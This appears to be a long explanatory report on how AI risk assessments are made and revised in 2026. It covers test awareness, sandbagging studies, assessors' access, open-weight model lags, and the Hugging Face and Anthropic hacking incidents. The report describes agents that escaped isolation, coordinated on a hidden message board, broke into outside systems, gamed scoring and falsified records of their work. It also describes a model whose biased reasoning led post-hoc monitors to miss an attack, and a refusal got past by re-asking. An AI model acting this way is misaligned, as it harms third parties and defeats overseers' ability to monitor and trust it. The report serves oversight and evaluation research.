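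A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty but would not correct a leading question, because everyone would read the same wording. The error could be in either direction. Staff who know that "yes" might delay a release have a reason to say "no", while people excited about their own model may overrate it. METR recommended that Anthropic use neutral wording and finer answer options, and report other measures that would give earlier warning of progress.

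### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from the company's automated behaviour tests. That figure excludes any suspicions the model didn't state. In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers also looked for internal signs of this suspicion in Mythos Preview. They estimated that it considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from their main behaviour tests, whether or not it said so. The two figures come from different methods, so they do not show that awareness doubled.

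Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release in February 2026. It found no blatant misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make an apparent improvement hard to interpret. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the two organisations' joint work has also shown that this awareness affects how models behave, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes. Some of the fall may therefore have come from the model recognising tests more often.

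Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a bigger problem for tests of ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to hide what they could do, and another team could not reliably tell them from ordinary models. Further training consistently restored the hidden ability, even with a single correct demonstration of the task. This training sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a higher score was not proof of sandbagging, but it is still the score that matters for a verdict on ability.

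Researchers have fewer good ways to fix tests of behaviour. They can make the tests more realistic and compare the results with records of ordinary use. Anthropic has also tried suppressing the signals inside Mythos Preview that are linked to recognising a test, to see whether the model would behave differently. None of these methods can show what a model would do in a high-stakes situation that has never arisen.

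### Errors towards alarm

Exams that reward textbook knowledge can make a model look more useful to an attacker than it is. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, forecasters expected about five times as many novices with models to succeed as did. Watching people do the work is the best check, though it takes months. A faster check is to give the model a novice's own confused description of a problem instead of an expert's question.

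Simulated targets without defenders exaggerate the danger because the attacker has unlimited time. On the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4, and both succeeded in every run that finished. Suppose defenders had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour. GPT-6 Astra would then get through unnoticed only about 1% of the time (0.9^42.6), and GPT-6.2 Astra about 20% (0.9^15.4). The 10% is invented, and real detection rates would vary during an attack, but two models with the same perfect score could pose very different risks to a guarded network. Testing them against active defenders would measure the difference.

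Uplift studies can exaggerate the danger by comparing people who have a model with people who have no internet access. Suppose 2% of novices would finish a task with no help, 10% with the internet, and 12% with the internet and a model. A study that compared the last group with novices who had no help would measure an uplift of ten percentage points, although the model added only two. In the laboratory trial, a control group without the internet would have had no access to YouTube, the resource participants most often named as helpful.

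The obvious remedy is to give the control group everything an attacker already has. This has become harder because search engines now show answers written by language models, so the control group also gets some help from AI.

### What outsiders can catch

METR caught the faults in Anthropic's February survey by reading the company's report, its non-public evidence and its answers to questions. Other errors can be found only with more access. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that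 one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR later studied the question inside Anthropic and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agreed. The finding makes the August wording look too reassuring, though it does not show that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, which uses a different baseline and covers progress in general.

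Few people can check METR's finding, because Anthropic redacted the figures that it thought might help competitors. On 4 December 2026, Pip White, who runs Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, refused to give a parliamentary committee the unredacted report. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Sharing the report in confidence would meet Anthropic's objection about competitors, but the committee would probably need technical help to judge the evidence.

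Outside assessors also need access before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an assessor cannot learn about those procedures by testing the model alone.

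### Who controls what assessors publish

Anthropic could veto METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, as it could the August review. METR still published its conclusion that the evidence was inadequate, so a veto does not always suppress criticism. But readers cannot know how much an assessor softened a review to avoid a veto.

In October, Anthropic gave up the veto for the METR team it was bringing into the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised the team access similar to an employee's. The team has company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how its models are built. Its other evaluators, including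 SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access it has agreed with OpenAI is not comparable to what Altman promised. The table compares the pilot's terms with those of METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI.

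| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
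| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | Whether it thinks redactions are justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

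OpenAI has no general veto over these reports, but the ban on publishing results about internal models has a similar effect for the models that may matter most. A company usually uses its most capable model internally before anyone else can examine it. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see them even if the public does not.

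OpenAI can also ask for delays. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before assessors publish it. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a faulty argument about risk, because publishing the fault would not help an attacker and readers may be relying on the argument in the meantime.

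Under the other two arrangements at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, while Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the programme as a whole because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but he agreed with other critics that it fell short of Altman's promise.

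One of those critics, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Employees can tell an assessor what it has missed, which is hard to discover from documents the company has selected. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

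An assessor with better access can still lack independence. In September, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It is better protected against financial pressure, because Anthropic does not pay it for this work and it takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026).

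Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Those regulators have legal powers over the banks, whereas METR can publish a criticism but cannot make Anthropic act on it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

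The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak even when the person responsible works on safety. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore has no easy way to report a flaw in a test through Apollo without telling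 management.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping that pledge. The pledge's wording could cover anything from METR's broad access at Anthropic to a short review of selected documents.

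Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This may be a considerable change for some of them. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety frameworks and gave seven of them zero for the involvement of internal auditors.

The accord is voluntary, and its minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Companies may therefore choose their auditors a month before there are settled standards for the controls those auditors will examine.

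## How does a correct assessment go out of date?

A verdict can be right when a developer publishes it and wrong a few months later. It can become too reassuring as people find ways to get more out of the same model, running it gets cheaper, and other companies publish models with similar abilities that anyone can download. It can also become too alarming, for instance when software makers fix the flaws that a model could exploit.

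### The same model learns to do more

Researchers had noticed this problem by 2023, when Davidson, Denain and colleagues published *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The paper reviewed "post-training enhancements", which are techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as connecting it to a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, or having several copies of it divide up a task.

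To compare these techniques, they estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with computing power *C* performs as well with the technique as a model trained with *C*′ does without it, the "compute-equivalent gain" is *C*′/*C*. For example, researchers taught a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then outscored GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. The gain on those questions was therefore more than 20, and teaching Toolformer to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much computing power as its original training.

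Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and the extra training typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. Some techniques greatly increased the compute needed to run the model. One, which generated 100 answers to each maths problem and picked the most promising, had a gain of more than 26 but multiplied that compute by 200.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, had little confidence in any single estimate, and did not know how much the techniques would achieve in combination. Many of the gains applied to only one kind of task. But the low cost matters for safety because many more people can afford to improve a finished model than to train a new one. An assessor can test a model with every known technique and reach the right verdict, but that verdict may be wrong a month later if somebody invents a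 new technique.

A more recent example is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which British and American government testers published in July 2026. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average, according to TechInformed. Three months after the assessment, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same base as K3 but much more training on top. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and a version of K3.1 Pro with all its training data solved 90.5%.

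The July finding described K3 fairly, but it was a poor guide to what the same base could do after further training. Moonshot had by then published K3's weights, so other organisations with enough computing power could have attempted similar training. Moonshot has not disclosed how much computing power it used, so we can't tell how many organisations had enough.

Models also perform better with larger token budgets. Claude Opus 4.6 got about six steps further through a simulated attack when the AI Security Institute gave it ten times as many tokens. If token prices fall tenfold, an attacker can get the same improvement without spending more.

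It is harder to say how much a model gains from working in many copies. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents to look for flaws in a browser and an operating system, but we can't tell from those results alone what a single copy would have done. Copies save time when the work can be divided. If ten copies could split a 40-hour attack evenly, they would finish in four hours, which might be before the next shift of security staff arrived. But they might also produce ten times as much detectable activity on the network per hour, and then the defenders would have about the same chance of noticing them as they would a single copy.

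### Attempts get cheaper

Suppose each attempt at an attack costs $500 and succeeds 1% of the time. The attacker needs 100 attempts on average, so one success costs $50,000 on average. If the price of an attempt then falls to $50 and the success rate rises to 10%, the attacker needs ten attempts on average, and the average cost of a success falls to $500.

From the first set of numbers, an assessor could reasonably have concluded that few criminals would bother at $50,000, but almost anyone can find $500. The change is easy to miss in test results because a model that fails nine times out of ten still looks unreliable.

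Real prices vary enough for this to matter. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of running pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that came out five months later, cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. The saving was smaller for a stronger pair. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12.

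A low price per attempt is less useful to an attacker if the model keeps failing, because the attacker cares about the cost of a success. It doesn't help at all with a step the model never completes. Using 100 million tokens on the institute's simulated company network would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with either Claude model, but DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network.

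Cheaper models also matter less when the model is a small part of the expense. If each attempt to grow a pathogen takes $5,000 of materials and several weeks of work, cutting the cost of the model from $500 to $50 makes the attempt only about 8% cheaper. For this reason, verdicts on cyberattacks, where the model is a larger part of the expense, should go out of date faster than verdicts on biological weapons.

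### Open models catch up

When a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The model may still refuse some requests, but people with the weights can often easily train it not to. Retraining isn't always necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, the AI Security Institute's testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

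The lag between closed and open models therefore roughly indicates how long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from attackers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

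The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged the leading models in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. Estimates for hacking are mostly longer. Barry based the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on an index of hacking ability, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open model. In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks.

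| Ability | Source | Date of estimate | Leading open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | Several | 4 months |
| General | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Hacking | AI Security Institute | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking | Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Hacking | AI Security Institute | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from June to November |

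In July, the institute did not know whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models had made that spring. The last row shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro has now caught up with Mythos 5, a closed model released after those jumps. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network, so neither yet matches the Astra models.

All these estimates start from the day a closed model became available. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best existing model is probably longer. That makes little difference to a hospital's security team, which needs to know how long it has between the first warning and the first download. The warning often comes with the closed model's release.

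Once attackers can download a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, the marginal risk of Mythos 5 falls even though the total danger has risen. A company that reports only marginal risk could therefore publish an improving rating that leaves out this increase.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit this problem before publishing the weights. It had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily with further training, although nobody had intended to train that ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced it to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

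Moonshot then tested how cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills affected its ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the model's choice. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Moonshot's figure for V4.1-Flash, an open model from its competitor DeepSeek, was 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

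The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, which had failed 66.7% of the time. General programming skill seems to account for much of the rest, and Moonshot could hardly remove that from a coding model. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material. Nobody has published what that would cost, but judging by the 2023 figures for extra training, it could be far less than the original model cost.

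Moonshot's justification is that it doesn't want an open model to extend what attackers can do, and that K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models released at least three months earlier. Moonshot also thinks public weights help defenders, such as people who maintain old code that security experts seldom check. This is an argument from marginal risk, and it is stronger for hacking than it would be for biological weapons, where defenders can't protect everyone within a few months. It also depends on defenders having used those three months to prepare.

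### The next model arrives before the next report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes the situation on 15 July, before the company released Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 followed in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anyone who relied on the report that winter would have been reading about models Anthropic had already replaced.

Some delay is unavoidable because it takes time to gather the evidence, write the report and check it. If that takes two months, as it did for Anthropic's pilot report, and the next report follows six months later, the first report's evidence will be eight months old when the new one replaces it. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would more than triple in those eight months (2^(8/4.7) ≈ 3.3).

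System cards fill part of the gap, but a model that stays inside the company, such as Model 2, may never get one.

A fixed schedule is also a poor way to decide when to reassess, because several releases in a row may change very little and then one changes a lot. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the Zero Energy network, and Astra succeeded in every run it finished. A company could state in each report which events would invalidate the verdict, such as a new model passing a particular test, and reassess as soon as one of them happens.

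### Forecasts can miss in both directions

A company could try to allow for the delay by predicting when models will reach a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong general records, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It published the results in 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

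The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts did not expect models to match the team until after 2030. A follow-up test with SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025.

The experts had therefore predicted that this ability would arrive at least five years later than it did, and they thought it would multiply the risk by five. But they had also been guessing what the test score would mean, and they could have been wrong about that too, so we can't conclude that the risk was now 1.5% a year.

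The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues partly tested people's forecasts. This time the forecasts erred the other way, and far fewer novices succeeded than predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that the general forecasters came closer than the experts in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also thought that chance would double if a future trial found that models made people five times as successful.

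Models reached the exam score much sooner than expected, but the score also turned out to mean less for novices. A company that had planned its safeguards around the experts' date would have had them ready years after models crossed the threshold as written. By luck, the safeguards might still have been ready before the danger arose.

### Changes that lower the risk

Risk can also fall while a model stays the same. If a model finds a way into a browser and the browser's maker fixes the flaw, that attack stops working on every computer that installs the update. Suppose a model can find 20 serious flaws in a program, and the program's makers use the same model to find and fix 15 of them. That leaves five for an attacker with that model to find. The model is now less dangerous to the people who use that program, though a stronger model may find flaws that this one missed.

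There are signs that defenders are trying to do this on a large scale. After a wave of critical flaws came to light in October 2026, Lambert's best guess in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) was that more people and money were going into patching the internet. Lambert also expected the number of newly discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before levelling off.

Patching carries its own risk, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that were public in Firefox's code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Defenders can reduce this risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering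 it.

An assessor can check whether defenses are improving by repeating an old test on up-to-date software. If Astra attacked the current versions of the same browser and operating system and succeeded less often than it did in the summer, the patches would have made a measurable difference. If it succeeded just as often, the patches would have removed particular flaws without making the products much harder to break into.

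## Which published verdicts had to be revised in 2026?

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its published risk ratings for misalignment and for known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". It now thought the weapons rating, which it had given in February, had been too low from the start. OpenAI did not withdraw a rating, but in July its agents broke out of a hacking test and into another company's systems, which showed that it had been wrong to think it could safely run such tests without its usual safeguards.

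### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software and to decide what safeguards they would need. It ran the test without the safeguards used in its public products, because they would have hidden some of the models' ability. Instead, it relied on isolating the agents, which were not supposed to reach the internet or one another. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" when it announced the incident.

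The agents found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's research systems, got onto the internet and set up a message board to share their discoveries. They then used exposed login details and more such flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove the attack, and some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates.

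| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity knocks out the service; OpenAI's security team rebuilds it and cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
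| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, makes it public |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The company's first announcement mentioned "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Its later analysis counted about 17,600 over two and a half days.

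OpenAI had a chance to stop this much sooner. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, so they fixed the flaws they could see. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests. The company later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

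OpenAI's account of the agents' motive also needed correcting. In July it said they had wanted the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

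About 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Together they did things that none could have done alone, so an assessor who tested single agents would have underestimated them. Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

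The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Such falsification is a problem for any verdict that relies on transcripts, including theirs. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

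OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It blamed the models' tendency to cheat, persist at impossible tasks, communicate without authorisation and adopt one another's goals, as well as its own missing safeguards. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complained that the company still regarded the problem as mostly prosaic.

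It is less clear whether OpenAI had also underrated its models' hacking ability. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that the models had already reached the Critical cyber threshold. But in September OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given that rating to the models behind the attack.

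OpenAI later ran a test with off-limits targets as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards pursued them in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. This is good evidence that Astra is less prone to this kind of cheating. But OpenAI designed the test after the incident, while stepping up training against the behaviours behind it, so Astra might do less well on a temptation that nobody had anticipated.

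### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the check on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. Claude broke into the systems of three organisations, and the first two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

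In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.) The models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also encouraged that its most recent model stopped after identifying its target as real.

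By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both operational security and the models' behaviour. On 9 September the company published a full assessment that withdrew much of the July account. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR. The first search had relied on AI agents, which missed a set of runs with internet access.

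| Model | What it did | July account | September assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Continued after recognising that the company was real | Reckless; it almost never questioned whether the company was a permitted target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Ignored strong evidence that the internet was real |
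| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it realised that the target was real | May have stopped by luck, since the attack usually continued in re-runs |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet discovered | Seems no worse than the others, but not yet studied in depth |

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

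The July account relied on the mistaken assumption that Claude's stated reasoning showed what it believed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. To test whether it believed this, Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the original had received during the attack, one at a time and without context. The copies classified 79% of them as probably coming from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

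Anthropic also replayed parts of the attack with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic gave it stronger signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when it was told explicitly in a message that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

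Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. It had seen milder forms of both before. But its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", partly because Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise with conflicting evidence about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

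Biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors meant to catch it. Anthropic's new monitors, which review chains of thought after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this behaviour reliably.

In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to tell how often they would do the same on a real network. Their statements are not very reassuring, because Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation when it wasn't.

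Training that accidentally rewards cheating may be part of the cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own tasks, all with flaws that let models cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems more severely than any of the company's public models did. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Developers had known for years that models cheat, but had mostly seen simple shortcuts.

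By 9 September, METR had agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the attacks. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR's access matters because Anthropic's first account was wrong, and the company still relies heavily on AI models to classify what its models did.

### Why the misalignment rating rose anyway

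Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, after the July account of the incidents but before the September assessment. The company raised the misalignment rating to "low" because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", but said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

The two statements are compatible. None of the incidents followed the routes to catastrophe that the report's formal argument concentrates on, such as sabotaging safety research. The models had not pursued hidden goals, and Anthropic thought they were poor at hiding. But they had done serious things that the company's tests had not predicted and its staff had not noticed. So Anthropic could still find each step of the argument plausible while being less sure that it had overlooked nothing.

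The decision was not unanimous. Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review a draft of the report using internal messages and documents. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the change was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic said the criticisms were fair but did not have time to address them fully. A Claude model's assessment of the safety of Claude models may be biased, though these criticisms went against the company's interest.

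Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic would notice if its models were misbehaving, given that it had found these attacks only after OpenAI's disclosure. The late discovery weakens any argument that relies on Anthropic not having seen a problem. It does not show that Anthropic would have missed an attack on its own systems, because Anthropic monitored its own coding agents better than it monitored outside tests.

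The September findings gave Anthropic another reason for the higher rating. In August it had considered the harm from known misalignment low because the bad behaviour looked like a model trying too hard to finish its task. The attacks fit that description but still did real damage, and the company wrote that they had changed its view of how severe the consequences of these familiar failures could be.

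### Similar behaviour outside the four incidents

In September, Anthropic also thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody had told Claude to attack anything. But not all the milder cases in its earlier system cards involved hacking. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer's processes to look for users' login details.

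On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own hacking tests. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's internet access was intentional this time, so an accidental connection does not explain every attack. The model was again running without its cyber safeguards.

Anthropic paused the hacking tests that outside partners run on its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Before each test, partners should check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. A model that is told it has no access, but then gets online, may conclude that the internet it sees is not real.

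### Eleven months without biological filters

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", largely because it had filters to block dangerous help. It assumed that those filters covered everyone who might misuse its models, but they did not cover the platforms on which contractors rate and test Claude's answers. Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in the February report.

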